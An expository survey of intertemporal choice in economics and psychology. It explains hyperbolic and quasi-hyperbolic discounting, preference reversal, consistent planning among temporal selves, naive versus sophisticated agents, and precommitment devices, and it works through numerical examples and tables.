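# How agents keep commitments to their future selves: intertemporal bargaining and precommitment

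## Why an agent abandons its own plans: discounting and preference reversal

Precommitment and intertemporal bargaining are two ways an agent can keep to a plan that it will later be tempted to drop. An agent precommits when it acts in advance to remove a later option or make it less attractive. For example, a saver might put money into an account that stays closed until December. Intertemporal bargaining, a term from the psychiatrist George Ainslie, can work even when the saver is free to withdraw the money. She leaves it alone because she takes today's choice as a sign of how she will choose on later days, and a withdrawal now would make her less confident that she will resist then. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have studied both methods, and they still disagree about how intertemporal bargaining works and whether it is rational.

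Intertemporal bargaining and precommitment address the same problem. An agent makes the plan that is best by its present preferences, learns nothing unexpected, and yet prefers something else when the time comes to act. Economists call this time inconsistency. It is familiar to dieters, smokers and people who put off their tax returns. Researchers usually study it through a choice between a smaller reward that comes sooner (SS) and a larger one that comes later (LL).

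### One choice from several distances

Let SS be worth 60 and LL 100, and let LL arrive one day after SS. Suppose that the agent values a reward of size A, at a delay of D days, at

V = A / (1 + kD)

where k measures how steeply value falls with delay. Here k = 1 per day.

| Time until SS | Value of SS | Value of LL | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 10.0 | 14.3 | LL |
| 2 days | 20.0 | 25.0 | LL |
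| 1 day | 30.0 | 33.3 | LL |
| 12 hours | 40.0 | 40.0 | neither |
| 6 hours | 48.0 | 44.4 | SS |
| none | 60.0 | 50.0 | SS |

Days ahead, the agent plans to wait for LL. If d is the number of days until SS, the two rewards are worth the same when 60/(1 + d) = 100/(2 + d), which gives d = ½. After that SS is worth more, and when it is available immediately, it is worth 60 and LL is worth 50. The agent therefore takes SS, whether or not it foresaw the switch. In this preference reversal, only the agent's distance from the rewards has changed, while the amounts, the one-day gap and k have stayed the same.

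### Three ways to discount

The formula above describes hyperbolic discounting, in which an extra day of delay reduces a reward's value by a smaller fraction the further away the reward already is. One more day halves the value of an immediate reward but takes only a seventh off the value of a reward five days away.

Under exponential discounting, the standard assumption in economics, V = Aδ^D, with δ between 0 and 1, so each extra day of delay multiplies the value by the same δ. In the running example, LL is worth 100δ/60 times as much as SS, and this ratio doesn't depend on the number of days until SS. The agent therefore prefers LL at every distance if δ is above 0.6, and SS at every distance if δ is below 0.6. An exponential agent can still be very impatient. With δ = 0.5, it values LL at 50 when SS is immediate, just as the hyperbolic agent does, and it takes SS. But it already planned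 to take SS five days earlier, so its preference hasn't reversed.

Quasi-hyperbolic, or β-δ, discounting lies between exponential and hyperbolic discounting. An immediate reward keeps its full value, A, while a delayed reward has the value V = βδ^D A, where β reduces the value of every delayed reward by the same proportion. Take β = 0.6 and δ = 0.9. A day before SS is due, LL is worth more than SS (48.6 against 32.4), but when SS is immediate, it is worth more than LL (60 against 54). Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced this function in 1968, and David Laibson's 1997 work made it popular among economists, who like it because it keeps most of the simple mathematics of exponential discounting. The reversal happens abruptly when SS becomes immediate, but Read, Frederick and Airoldi (2012) point out in *Four days later in Cincinnati* that the model doesn't specify how long the present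 lasts. They also note that over long delays the hyperbolic discount rate falls towards zero, so remote rewards keep some weight, whereas the β-δ agent continues to discount them at a constant rate until they have almost no value.

Exponential discounting is the only kind that always avoids preference reversal. Strotz (1955) proved this in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, which considers a person who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time and may revise the plan whenever he likes. He will keep his original plan only if the weights he gives to future dates tomorrow are a constant multiple of the weights he gives to the same dates today. If all the weights grow in the same proportion, his ranking of plans stays the same. Otherwise, some pair of dates changes in relative importance, and so does the best division of consumption between them. If the weights depend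 only on delay, only an exponential function has this property. For example, an exponential discounter who decides in 1956 how to split spending between 1957 and 1958 will make the same split in 1957.

The result concerns discounting by distance from the present. Weights attached to calendar dates, however uneven, give an agent no reason to revise a plan. In Strotz's example, a man may care especially about drinking champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday. That reason gets no stronger as the day approaches.

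### Temporal selves

We can treat the agent five days before SS and the agent at the moment of choice as two temporal selves, meaning the same agent with the preferences it has at each time. Ainslie describes their relation as "limited warfare among successive motivational states". The warfare is limited because the two selves want much the same things. For example, both would prefer 100 to 60 if the delays were equal.

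Strotz took the idea further and called the individual over time "an infinity of individuals". He compared him to a family of brothers in which the eldest divides the yearly income of an estate, and everyone knows that he will die next and that another brother, with other favourites, will take over. He concluded that respecting a consumer's own preferences has no clear meaning here unless someone first decides which date's preferences to respect. The arithmetic of the 60/100 choice requires only one agent whose ranking of two rewards depends on when it ranks them, so the argument so far doesn't depend on temporal selves being separate persons.

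### New preferences and new information

People also abandon plans for good reasons, such as having learned something new. Strotz set those cases aside by asking whether a person would keep to his plan if his expectations about his future desires and means all proved correct. Only a reversal under that condition is a failure of self-control.

Researchers have not always distinguished preference reversals caused by discounting from those caused by mistaken predictions. In 1984, Jay Christensen-Szalanski found that many women who had opposed anaesthesia in childbirth changed their minds once labour became painful, and several later authors cited this as hyperbolic discounting. Those authors rarely mention that nearly all the women who switched were first-time mothers, who, as Read and colleagues point out, could easily have underestimated the pain. Women who had given birth before mostly kept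 to their choice.

Peter Sozou showed in 1998 that uncertainty can even reproduce the hyperbola exactly. Suppose an agent does not care about delay, but each day brings a fixed risk, of unknown size, that the promised rewards will vanish. If its beliefs about the daily hazard rate follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the chance that a reward survives D days is 1/(1 + D). Five days before SS is due, this agent values SS at 10 and LL at 14.3, as in the table. Its preference does not reverse when SS comes due, because five days without a loss are evidence that the risk is low. Its estimate of the chance that LL survives one more day has risen from 1/2 to 6/7, so it now values LL at about 86 and SS at 60, and it waits as planned.

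Most experiments ask people on a single day to choose between rewards that are close and between rewards that are further off. If the answers differ, the experimenters infer that the same people would break their plans. This inference fails for Sozou's agent, and also for a boy in an example from Read and colleagues. The boy prefers $100 now to $110 in four weeks because his girlfriend's birthday falls in between, but he would choose the later $110 if both sums were delayed by six months. An experimenter has to ask the same person about the same rewards on two different days to observe a broken plan.

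### Where the hyperbola came from

Strotz had no measurements, but he supposed that most people are "born" with discount functions that overvalue the near future, and that parents and society train them to plan using a constant discount rate.

In animal experiments, the psychologist Richard Herrnstein found that animals divide their time between two sources of food in proportion to the rate and size of the rewards and in inverse proportion to the delays, a regularity known as the matching law. Ainslie applied this law to a single choice between SS and LL. If value varies inversely with delay, its graph is a hyperbola, and adding the same delay to both rewards can turn a preference for SS into one for LL. (The 1 in the denominator, from a formula that James Mazur proposed in 1987, keeps the value of an immediate reward from becoming infinite.) Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green reported in 1972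 that pigeons would commit themselves in advance to the larger reward. In Ainslie's own experiments of 1974, some pigeons learned to use a device whose only effect was to prevent them from switching to SS later. These results carry so much weight in Ainslie's argument partly because a wish to look prudent to the experimenter can't explain a pigeon's choices.

### Do people discount this way?

On the usual survey questions, people seem to reverse their preferences as the smaller reward gets closer. When Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma offered people a choice between a smaller sum and a larger one four weeks later, 82% took the smaller sum if it was immediate, and 37% took it if it was 26 weeks away.

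Harrison and Lau (2005), in *Is the evidence for hyperbolic discounting in humans just an experimental artefact?*, think that such figures may have little to do with time preference. A subject who chooses between money today and more money next month is comparing cash with a stranger's promise, and may want extra for the risk and inconvenience. Experimenters can address this with a front-end delay, which postpones both payments so that both are promises. Maribeth Coller and Melonie Williams compared choices with and without a 30-day front-end delay, and in Harrison and Lau's reanalysis, discount rates were 28 percentage points higher without it. The 95% confidence interval runs from 3 to 52 points, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Field experiments in Denmark with a front-end delay found roughly the same rate whatever the length of the wait. Andersen, Lau and Harrison, in *Discounting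 Behavior*, later estimated an average rate of 9% and found no evidence for β-δ discounting and only modest evidence for other departures from a constant rate.

An experiment with a front-end delay cannot distinguish a β-δ agent from an exponential one, because when both payments lie in the future, β multiplies both and drops out of the comparison. Harrison and Lau admit this and doubt that any credible experiment could distinguish the two. A front-end delay can still test the smooth hyperbola, under which the measured discount rate should keep falling as the wait lengthens. The Danish results count against the smooth hyperbola for adults choosing about money.

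Studies that follow people over time disagree about whether they shift towards an earlier, smaller payment as it gets near. Ainslie and Varda Haendel offered 23 patients in a substance abuse programme a sum on Friday or 25% more on the following Monday, and let them choose again on Friday. They saw 26 shifts towards the early payment and 4 towards the later one, but the first choice was not binding, and patients who had been through a round knew it. Serdar Sayman and Ayse Onculer used almost the same design with business students and found the opposite, with 66 shifts towards waiting and 29 towards the early sum. Read and colleagues removed the group setting and made the first choices look binding. In one experiment, 128 people chose each Tuesday for four weeks between sums such as £20 and £21 a week apart, and made 44 shifts towards the earlier sum and 42 towards the later one. A second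 experiment used gift certificates of $20 and $21, with the immediate one delivered within the hour, and found 19 shifts towards the earlier certificate and 20 towards the later one. Many people changed their minds in these two experiments, but the nearness of the payment did not push them in either direction.

No single curve fits everybody, either. When Harrison, Andre Hofmeyr and others fit curves to the financial choices of individual adults, exponential curves describe about half of the subjects better. Ainslie's answer, which resembles Strotz's supposition, is that children and other animals discount hyperbolically, so consistent adults must have learned to compensate. He argues that this learning shows most with money, which invites mental arithmetic. Read and colleagues object that this treats impatience as the real preference and patience as a disguise, without evidence that impatience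 is more basic. The objection seems right for the adult data, since Ainslie's answer lets the theory accommodate both consistent and inconsistent adults. The theory must then rely on evidence from children and animals, and the animal evidence is also open to challenge. Ross (2021), in *Is resolve mainly about resisting hyperbolic discounting?*, observes that a bee that feeds at the flower in front of it, and leaves a richer patch over the hill, may be responding to the chance of a wasp there. Animals in the wild seldom face options that differ only in time, and animals in a laboratory may not recognize that theirs do.

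Ainslie has continued to defend hyperbolic discounting. In *A bazaar of opinions mostly fit within picoeconomics* (2005), his reply to Harrison, Lau and other critics, he called the evidence for it "overwhelming". In *Reply to commentaries to willpower with and without effort* (2021), he reported no apparent disagreement among his commentators that people discount prospective rewards hyperbolically. That is a generous reading, given that Ross had contributed to the exchange.

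### Appetite as the rival explanation

George Loewenstein, an economist who works on emotion, traces impulses to arousal. The smell of frying bacon makes people want bacon, but people can usually soon eat the food they smell, so the effect of the smell can easily be mistaken for an effect of the short delay. In one version of the theory, every reward has a "hot" part, which loses value quickly with delay, and a "cool" part, which loses it slowly. When the reward is close, the hot part temporarily dominates and preferences reverse, even though neither part is discounted hyperbolically.

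There is good evidence that arousal matters. Sexual arousal makes people less patient about money as well as sex. The theory also fits the contrast between gift certificates, which are not very exciting, and snacks. When Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked people to choose between fruit and junk food a week ahead and again just before eating, 70 choices changed to junk food and 5 to fruit.

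Ainslie accepts that arousal causes some impulses but denies that it causes all of them. In his work with Haendel, some people who preferred $50 in three months to $100 in nine no longer preferred the $50 when both payments were delayed by another nine months. Both payments were too distant to arouse anyone in either choice, though these were survey answers, so nobody broke an actual plan. He also cites procrastination, which seems to involve no appetite to arouse. That is the better example, although dread of a task may itself be a visceral state.

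An agent that wants to protect a plan often doesn't need to decide which account is right, since under either one it can expect its preference to reverse at a foreseeable moment. The shape of the curve matters more for any remedy that adds up the values of many future rewards. With k = 1, a hyperbolic agent values a reward ten days away at one eleventh of its full value, while an exponential agent that discounts the first day just as steeply values it at less than a thousandth.

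## Planning around later selves who will not obey

An agent that expects its preference to reverse cannot simply choose the plan it likes best today, because it will not carry that plan out. Strotz described three ways an agent whose preference will reverse might behave, depending on whether it foresees the reversal and whether it can bind itself. An example with a small budget shows how the three differ.

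Suppose a woman has £120 to spend over three months. Her utility from each month's spending is its logarithm, and she discounts with β = 1/2 and δ = 1, so she always gives the current month a weight of 1 and each later month a weight of 1/2. With logarithmic utility, the best plan divides the money in proportion to the weights, so in month 1 she wants to spend £60 now and £30 in each of the next two months.

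If she doesn't foresee the change in her preferences, she spends £60 and plans to split the rest equally. When month 2 arrives, it has a weight of 1 and month 3 still has a weight of ½, so she divides the remaining £60 into £40 and £20. She makes a new plan every month and follows only its first step. Strotz called such a person a spendthrift, and economists now call her naive.

If she foresees the change and can bind herself, she might precommit to her original plan by giving £60 to a trustee who will pay her £30 a month.

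If she foresees the change but has no trustee, she can follow Strotz's recommendation of consistent planning, which means finding "the best plan among those that he will actually follow". Economists call an agent that plans this way sophisticated. She knows that in month 2 she will spend two-thirds of whatever is left, so she rules out the equal split. Her foresight gives her a reason to save more in month 1, because month 3 will otherwise be lean, and a reason to save less, because her month-2 self will take too much of anything she saves. Robert Pollak showed in 1968 that with logarithmic utility the two reasons cancel, so despite her foresight she spends £60, £40 and £20, just as the naive woman does.

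### A game among temporal selves

Economists now treat consistent planning as a game among an agent's selves at different dates, each of which controls only the action at its own date. If there is a last date, we can solve the game by backward induction. We work out what the last self will do in every situation it might face, then what the self before it will do given those choices, and so on back to the present.

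The solution is an intrapersonal equilibrium, which the survey *Who Are I* (He and Zhou, 2021) defines as follows. A plan û gives an action û(t, x) for every date t and state x, where the state is whatever matters for the remaining choices, such as the money left. Let J(t, x; u) be how much the self at t values taking action u in state x if all later selves follow û. The plan is an intrapersonal equilibrium if, at every t and x, the action û(t, x) maximizes J(t, x; u).

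No self can then do better by changing its own action alone. This condition is weaker than agreement, because the woman's month-1 self would still prefer £60, £30 and £30. The plan also has to cover situations that never arise, because a self may act now to avoid one of them.

Strotz's own solution was simpler. He concluded that a consistent planner discounts exponentially, at a constant rate equal to the rate at which his true discount function is falling at the present moment. For a hyperbolic agent with k = 1 per day, each day of delay then cuts a reward's value to about 37% of what it was. Such a planner never changes his mind, but he is as impatient about a delay next year as about one today. Strotz reached this result by fixing the total each self could spend during its brief turn and letting it rearrange spending only within that turn, so no self could overspend at its successors'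 expense. The equilibrium definition drops that restriction, so a self may overspend, and its successors then do the best they can with what remains.

### One ticket and four films

In the budget example, foresight made no difference to what the woman spent. In *Doing It Now or Later*, a 1999 paper about activities that a person must do exactly once, O'Donoghue and Rabin show that foresight can also do harm. In their example, a cinema shows a mediocre film this Saturday, a good one next week, a great one the week after, and the best one, with Johnny Depp, in week 4. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, and the agent has one ticket. Again β = 1/2 and δ = 1, so every later film counts for half its value.

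| Week | Film tonight | Naive: value of waiting | Naive choice | Sophisticated: value of waiting | Sophisticated choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6.5 (week 4) | wait | 2.5 (week 2) | go |
| 2 | 5 | 6.5 (week 4) | wait | 4 (week 3) | go |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 (week 4) | go | 6.5 (week 4) | go |
| 4 | 13 | none | go | none | go |

The naive agent reasons forwards. In weeks 1 and 2 it expects to hold out for the Depp film, which it discounts by half to 6.5, so it waits. In week 3 it prefers that night's film, worth 8, to the Depp film at 6.5, so it uses the ticket.

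The sophisticated agent's reasoning is easiest to follow by reading its columns from the bottom up. It knows that in week 3 it would give in and see the great film. In week 2, that film would be worth only 4 to it, so it would rather see the good film that night for 5. In week 1, it foresees that waiting would bring it only the good film, worth 2.5, so it sees the mediocre one for 3.

A time-consistent agent would see the Depp film. The naive agent sees the great film and the sophisticated agent sees the worst of the four, although the two have identical preferences. The sophisticated agent's week-1 self would rather see the great film, which it values at half of 8, than the film it does see, which it values at 3. But it knows that if it waited, its week-2 self would use the ticket.

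### One film to miss

Now suppose the agent must miss one of the films because it has to spend one of the four Saturdays writing a report. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whichever Saturday the agent chooses, so the only difference between the Saturdays is which film it misses.

| Week | Cost tonight | Naive: cost of waiting | Naive choice | Sophisticated: cost of waiting | Sophisticated choice |
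|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 (week 2) | wait | 2.5 (week 2) | wait |
| 2 | 5 | 4 (week 3) | wait | 6.5 (week 4) | write |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 (week 4) | wait | 6.5 (week 4) | wait |
| 4 | 13 | none | write | none | write |

Each week the naive agent puts off the report, expecting to write it the following Saturday, and it ends up missing the Depp film. The sophisticated agent knows that in week 3 it would choose the great film over the report. Seen from week 2, waiting would therefore mean missing the Depp film, a loss of 6.5, so it writes the report then, at a loss of 5. In week 1 it can safely see the mediocre film, because it correctly expects to write the report in week 2. This time no temporal self prefers the naive agent's outcome.

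In both examples the sophisticated agent acts sooner, and O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that in their model it never acts later than a naive agent with the same preferences. It expects less from waiting because it doesn't trust itself to use the extra time well. Acting sooner helps when the agent tends to put off something unpleasant, and usually hurts when it tends to do something pleasant too soon. One exception is when a later opportunity is very tempting but would eventually do more harm than the pleasure is worth. A sophisticated agent may avoid that opportunity by settling for an earlier one, while a naive agent waits and takes it.

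A sophisticated agent may even do unpleasant work earlier than a time-consistent agent would. In another of their examples, a student must write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday, and will miss that day's sports broadcast. The paper is worth 12 if she writes it on Friday and 18 on either other day, and the broadcasts are worth 3, 8 and 13, in that order. Saturday is best overall. But with β = 1/2, she knows that on Saturday she would put the work off until Sunday. She therefore writes a worse paper on Friday, which an observer could easily mistake for unusual patience.

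### When a small bias is enough

A β of 1/2 is extreme, but a much weaker bias can do just as much damage if the agent has enough chances to give in to it. Suppose β = 0.9 and a job takes one hour in week 1 and 10% longer with each week of delay, with a deadline in week 53. Waiting another week always looks slightly better than doing the job now, because 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99, which is less than 1. The naive agent therefore waits until the deadline and spends 142 hours on the job, while the sophisticated agent does it in week 1.

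If we replace the job with a prize that grows by 10% a week, foresight becomes harmful. The naive agent waits until week 52 and takes a prize 129 times its original size. The sophisticated agent knows that in week 52 it would take the prize rather than wait for week 53. It therefore knows that in week 51 it would take the prize rather than wait for week 52. The same reasoning applies to each earlier week, so it takes the prize in week 1 at its original size. O'Donoghue and Rabin compare this unwinding to a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, where neither player cooperates at the start because neither expects cooperation at the end.

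Such results depend on very exact calculation. If the deadline for the growing job were week 52 instead of week 53, the sophisticated agent would do it in week 2 instead of week 1, because its plan, worked out backward from the deadline, alternates between working and waiting. In his lecture slides *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, Sarver (2024) calls this pattern "a bit strange and potentially unrealistic". He attributes it partly to backward induction, which has implausible consequences in other games too, and partly to the fixed deadline and perfectly predictable costs. When Gabriel Carroll and colleagues made the costs uncertain and removed the deadline in 2009, the agent followed a simpler rule and acted whenever the cost fell below a threshold.

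### Underestimating one's own bias

Most people probably know something about their weaknesses but not how serious they are. Economists describe such partially naive agents with a second number, β̂, which is the β an agent expects to have in future. If β̂ = β, the agent is sophisticated, and if β̂ = 1, it is fully naive. An agent in between predicts what a sophisticated agent with bias β̂ would do later, then chooses its best action today using its real β.

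Sarver applies this to the missed film, keeping β at 1/2.

| β̂ | If it waits in week 1, it expects to write the report in | It actually writes it in | Film missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.615 | week 2 | week 2 | 5 |
| 0.615 to 0.625 | week 3 | week 1 | 3 |
| 0.625 to 1 | week 2 | week 4 | 13 |

With β̂ = 0.62, the agent thinks it would write the report in week 3, since 0.62 × 13 is just over 8. It also thinks that in week 2 it would put the work off until then, since 0.62 × 8 is just under 5. In week 1, it therefore expects that waiting would mean missing the great film, at a discounted cost of 4, so it writes the report at once for 3. A little more optimism would lead to the worst outcome. But here the agent reaches the best outcome through a mistaken forecast, so making an agent's self-knowledge more accurate doesn't always improve its behaviour.

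Sarver proves that in any given problem, an agent whose β̂ is close enough to β behaves like a sophisticated one. But however small the gap, it will harm the agent in some other problem. If β = 0.8, β̂ = 0.9 and a job takes 20% more effort each week it is delayed, the agent always expects to do the job next week, because 0.9 × 1.2 is more than 1. When next week comes, it waits again, because 0.8 × 1.2 is less than 1.

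To measure partial naivety, an experimenter must estimate β and β̂ separately. The gap between what people choose in advance and what they choose when the time comes gives an estimate of β. Their forecasts of their own choices give an estimate of β̂, and so does the price they will pay for a binding device, since a fully naive agent sees no use for one. O'Donoghue and Rabin think everyday behaviour suggests a mixture of foresight and naivety. People join savings clubs and check into alcohol clinics, but they also keep predicting that they will have the willpower to stop smoking tomorrow.

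Extending a deadline offers another test of whether an agent foresees its own bias. Suppose the report is due after two weeks, so only the films worth 3 and 5 are at stake. Both the naive and the sophisticated agent write it in week 2. If they have a third week from the outset, the naive agent writes it in week 3, but the sophisticated agent writes it in week 1 because it foresees that it would otherwise wait until week 3 too. Neither a naive agent nor an exponential discounter would finish earlier because it had more time, so a person who does must have some foresight about their own bias.

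### From generations to savings accounts

Most economists who model time inconsistency assume that agents are fully sophisticated, partly because this means having correct expectations, which they assume elsewhere. Phelps and Pollak introduced the β-δ function to describe a society in which each generation cares about its descendants but favours itself over all of them. Each generation decides how much to save knowing that the next will do the same. Laibson later applied the same mathematics to one person's successive selves.

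*Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Laibson, 1997) models a consumer who can hold her wealth as liquid savings, which she can spend at once, or as an illiquid asset, which she must start selling one period before she gets the money. Today's self therefore can't spend the asset today, and selling it would only give the next self more cash. By keeping most of her wealth in the illiquid asset, the consumer limits each later self's spending to roughly its income and liquid savings.

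The model predicts that spending will follow income closely and that people will spend more readily from some assets than from others. It also implies that having more options can make a consumer worse off. *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* suggests that financial innovation lowered American saving rates by making assets easier to turn into cash, and that it may have reduced welfare by providing "too much" liquidity. This could explain the fall in saving, but the pattern of spending is weak evidence for it, because people who simply cannot borrow would also spend in line with their income.

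Laibson (1996), in *Hyperbolic Discount Functions, Undersaving, and Savings Policy*, estimated that such consumers would give up nine-tenths of a year's income to have the government introduce the best saving incentives that cost it no revenue. The estimate comes from a simulated economy that matched survey data on how far people say they undersave. It shows how large the problem is if the model is right, but nobody has observed people paying that much.

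### Continuous time and multiple equilibria

Backward induction needs a last date to start from, and without one there may be several equilibria. Sarver describes an agent that would rather do a task next week than now, but would rather do it now than in two weeks. If there is no deadline, "act in odd weeks" and "act in even weeks" are both equilibria. An agent that switched between them every week, so that it always expected to act the following week, would never do the task. Economists usually rule this out by assuming that the agent's expectations about any given week stay the same. *A Time-Inconsistent Dynkin Game* (Huang and Zhou, 2021) describes consistent planning as a search in two stages, first for the plans that later selves will follow and then for the best of them. Mathematicians have proved that when the only choice is when to stop waiting, and people discount in one of the usual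 hyperbolic ways, some equilibrium is at least as good as every other for the present self and all later ones.

Much of the recent mathematics concerns agents that can act at every instant. Björk, Khapko and Murgoci (2016), in *Time Inconsistent Stochastic Control in Continuous Time*, explain that the ordinary definition of equilibrium then fails because a self that controls a single instant has no effect and so never has a reason to deviate. They instead let the self control a short interval, divide its gain from deviating by the length of the interval, and require that this ratio not be positive in the limit as the interval shrinks to zero. He and Zhou point out that a gain proportional to the square of the interval's length passes this test, although the self would still profit from deviating. A stricter definition excludes every such gain, but it leaves some standard investment problems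 without an equilibrium, and researchers have proposed an intermediate definition. General proofs that an equilibrium exists or is unique mostly cover cases in which the agent's actions do not affect the volatility of its circumstances. Research has since extended to groups of time-inconsistent agents. Possamaï and Rossato (2025), in *Variance strikes back*, study investors who each play one game against their own later selves and another against everyone else, and show that under certain conditions the equilibria approach a simpler limit as the number of investors grows.

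### Why a promise to oneself changes nothing here

In all these examples, each self responds only to the present state, such as the money left or the film showing, and a resolution changes neither. If the agent with one ticket swears in week 1 to save it for the Depp film, its week-3 self will still compare 8 tonight with half of 13 next week, and will still go tonight. A week of restraint doesn't help either, because the week-3 comparison is the same however hard the agent found week 2. The week-2 self knows this, so it has no reason to give up a film worth 5 to keep the promise.

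The agent could change the situation its later selves face by giving the ticket to a friend until week 4. Without such a friend, the promise could matter only if breaking it changed what later selves would do. That can't happen in the four-week cinema example, even if later selves remember everything. The week-3 self has one best choice whatever happened before, and therefore so do the selves in weeks 2 and 1. Past conduct can matter only when the agent will face later choices with more than one reasonable option.

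## Precommitment: removing or taxing later options

An agent that gives its cinema ticket to a friend while it still prefers the better film changes the choice its later selves will face. The same method works for the choice between 60 and 100. When SS falls due, it is worth 60 and LL is worth 50, so the agent will wait if taking SS carries an immediate penalty of more than 10.

A later penalty has to be larger, because the agent discounts penalties as well as rewards. If the penalty comes a day after the agent takes SS, it must exceed 20. If it comes a week after, it must exceed 80, which is more than SS itself is worth.

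The agent must also arrange the penalty more than 12 hours before SS is due, because after that it prefers SS and no longer wants to bind itself. Five days ahead, a sophisticated agent expects to take SS, which it values at 10. With a penalty in place it would get LL, which it values at 14.3, so the penalty is worth 4.3 to it. That value rises to about 5.1 two and a half days ahead and falls to zero at 12 hours.

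### When circumstances change

If all goes as expected, the agent never has to pay an effective penalty. But suppose an emergency might make the smaller reward worth 160 on the day it is due. The table shows what each arrangement is worth to the agent five days ahead.

| Arrangement | No emergency | Emergency |
|---|---|---|
| No binding | takes SS: 10.0 | takes SS: 26.7 |
| SS removed | waits for LL: 14.3 | waits for LL: 14.3 |
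| Penalty of 11 on SS | waits for LL: 14.3 | takes SS and pays: 24.8 |

Removing SS is better than doing nothing only if the chance of an emergency is below about 26%. The penalty is better than doing nothing as long as that chance is below about 70%, because it stops the agent from taking SS on a whim but not in an emergency.

The penalty's own weakness is that the agent must know how strong the temptation will be. Suppose it chooses a penalty of 11, but on the day LL seems worth only 40. It then takes SS anyway and keeps 49 instead of 60. Raising the penalty only does more harm until it is large enough to make the agent wait. A penalty of 19 would leave it with 41, while a penalty of 21 would make it wait.

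Some critics object to precommitment in general because the later self knows more than the earlier one. *The ethics of anti-love drugs qua precommitment strategy* (2025) replies that people don't always use their latest information well. For example, someone who has ended a relationship may feel the loss so sharply that they forget why they left. This is a good answer when the later self is merely tempted, but not in the emergency above, where the later self has learned something the earlier self would also have wanted to act on.

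### Ways to bind a later self

An agent can remove a tempting option, for example by installing software that blocks websites or deleting a distracting app from an iPad (Laibson 2018). The agent can also attach a penalty to the option, as in Laibson's example of an academic who promises three colleagues $1,000 each if he fails to finish a draft by 11:59 pm on Friday. The website stickK lets people make similar contracts. The penalty can also be effort, as with Clocky, an alarm clock that rolls away from the bed, or embarrassment, as when a smoker tells her friends that she is quitting.

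Delaying access can work as well as a penalty. In the 60/100 example, if the agent can ask for SS only when it falls due, a five-hour wait is enough because it lowers the value of SS to slightly less than 50. If the agent can ask in advance, the notice period must be longer than 12 hours, so that it has to ask while it still prefers LL. Buying a pint of ice cream instead of a gallon, another of Laibson's examples, combines a delay with a penalty, since anyone who wants more must go back to the shop.

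Finally, the agent can give control to somebody else. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. He also tells the sailors to ignore any later order to change course, because a person who can release him in an emergency can also give in to his pleading. The reliability of this kind of precommitment therefore depends on how well the other person can tell a good reason from an excuse.

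### Binding oneself and binding others

The economist Thomas Schelling described a different use of binding in "An Essay on Bargaining" in 1956, at about the time Strotz was writing about consumers. A negotiator can limit his own options to make a threat or an offer believable. A general who burns the bridges behind his army shows the enemy that his troops can't retreat, so the enemy has to expect a fight. In the 1970s Schelling also applied the idea to smokers and dieters, whom he described as having two selves in conflict.

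The philosopher Jon Elster made Odysseus the standard example in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). He argued that people are rational enough to make plans but too weak to reliably follow them, so they must "achieve rationality by indirect means". He extended the argument to politics and suggested that voters set up central banks to stop themselves from meddling with interest rates. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he partly withdrew this, because people who write constitutions are often trying to bind others, such as future majorities.

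The general has to burn his bridges where the enemy can see them or hear of it, since the point is to change what the enemy expects. He may have no fear that his own preferences will change. A dieter who throws out the biscuits is trying to change only her own later choice, so it works just as well in secret. (An agent that faces someone able to predict its choices is in a position closer to the general's.)

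A woman may lock up her savings to keep them from herself, her husband, or both, and no one can tell which from the bank's records. In *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, Laibson (2015) therefore counts a restriction as commitment only if it has no other benefit, such as a tax advantage or more control within the household.

### When resisting is the cost

So far the agent has bound itself because it expected to give in. It might also expect to resist and want to avoid the struggle, which is the possibility that Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, set out to model. In their example, a woman chooses a restaurant in the morning and a meal at lunchtime. Each meal x has a commitment utility u(x), which is how much she values it when it is the only meal available, and a temptation utility v(x), which measures how much she craves it at lunchtime. She values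 a menu A at

U(A) = max[u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

where x and y can be any meals on the menu. At lunchtime she chooses the meal with the highest u + v. If that isn't the most tempting meal, the difference in v between the two is her cost of self-control.

Suppose a vegetarian dish has u = 10 and v = 1, and a hamburger has u = 4. If the restaurant serves only the vegetarian dish, the menu is worth 10 to her. The table shows what happens when it serves both dishes.

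| v of the hamburger | u + v, vegetarian dish | u + v, hamburger | She eats | Value of the menu | Gain from removing the hamburger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 5 | vegetarian dish | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 11 | 9 | vegetarian dish | 6 | 4 |
| 9 | 11 | 13 | hamburger | 4 | 6 |

This model differs from Strotz's in the middle row. The woman would pay to have the hamburger taken off the menu even though she would never order it, whereas Strotz's sophisticated agent would pay only to remove an option that a later self would choose. A weak penalty can also help her. If a surcharge reduced the hamburger's v from 5 to 3, her cost of self-control would fall from 4 to 2, and she would never pay the surcharge. A penalty that doesn't change the choice can't help Strotz's agent and may do harm.

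Gul and Pesendorfer derive their formula from four axioms about preferences between menus. Three adapt standard axioms of expected utility theory. The fourth, Set Betweenness, requires that if menu A is at least as good as menu B, then a menu that combines them is no better than A and no worse than B. An ordinary agent would value the combined menu as much as A, since it could ignore everything in B. The axiom reflects an assumption that temptation depends only on the most tempting item on a menu, so the model doesn't cover someone who finds ten desserts harder to refuse than one.

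This woman has the same preferences in the morning and at lunchtime, so removing the hamburger makes her unambiguously better off, whereas in Strotz's model it would help her morning self and hurt her lunchtime self. Yet if temptation is irresistible, Gul and Pesendorfer's agent acts just like Strotz's. In *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice* (2002), they claim that, in finite problems, their approach covers everything that time-inconsistent agents do. Bénabou and Pycia show in *Dynamic Inconsistency and Self-Control* that the same formula can also describe a costly conflict between a far-sighted "planner" and an impulsive "doer", which Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin introduced in 1981. We therefore can't tell from a person's choices between menus whether she has one set of preferences or two selves that disagree.

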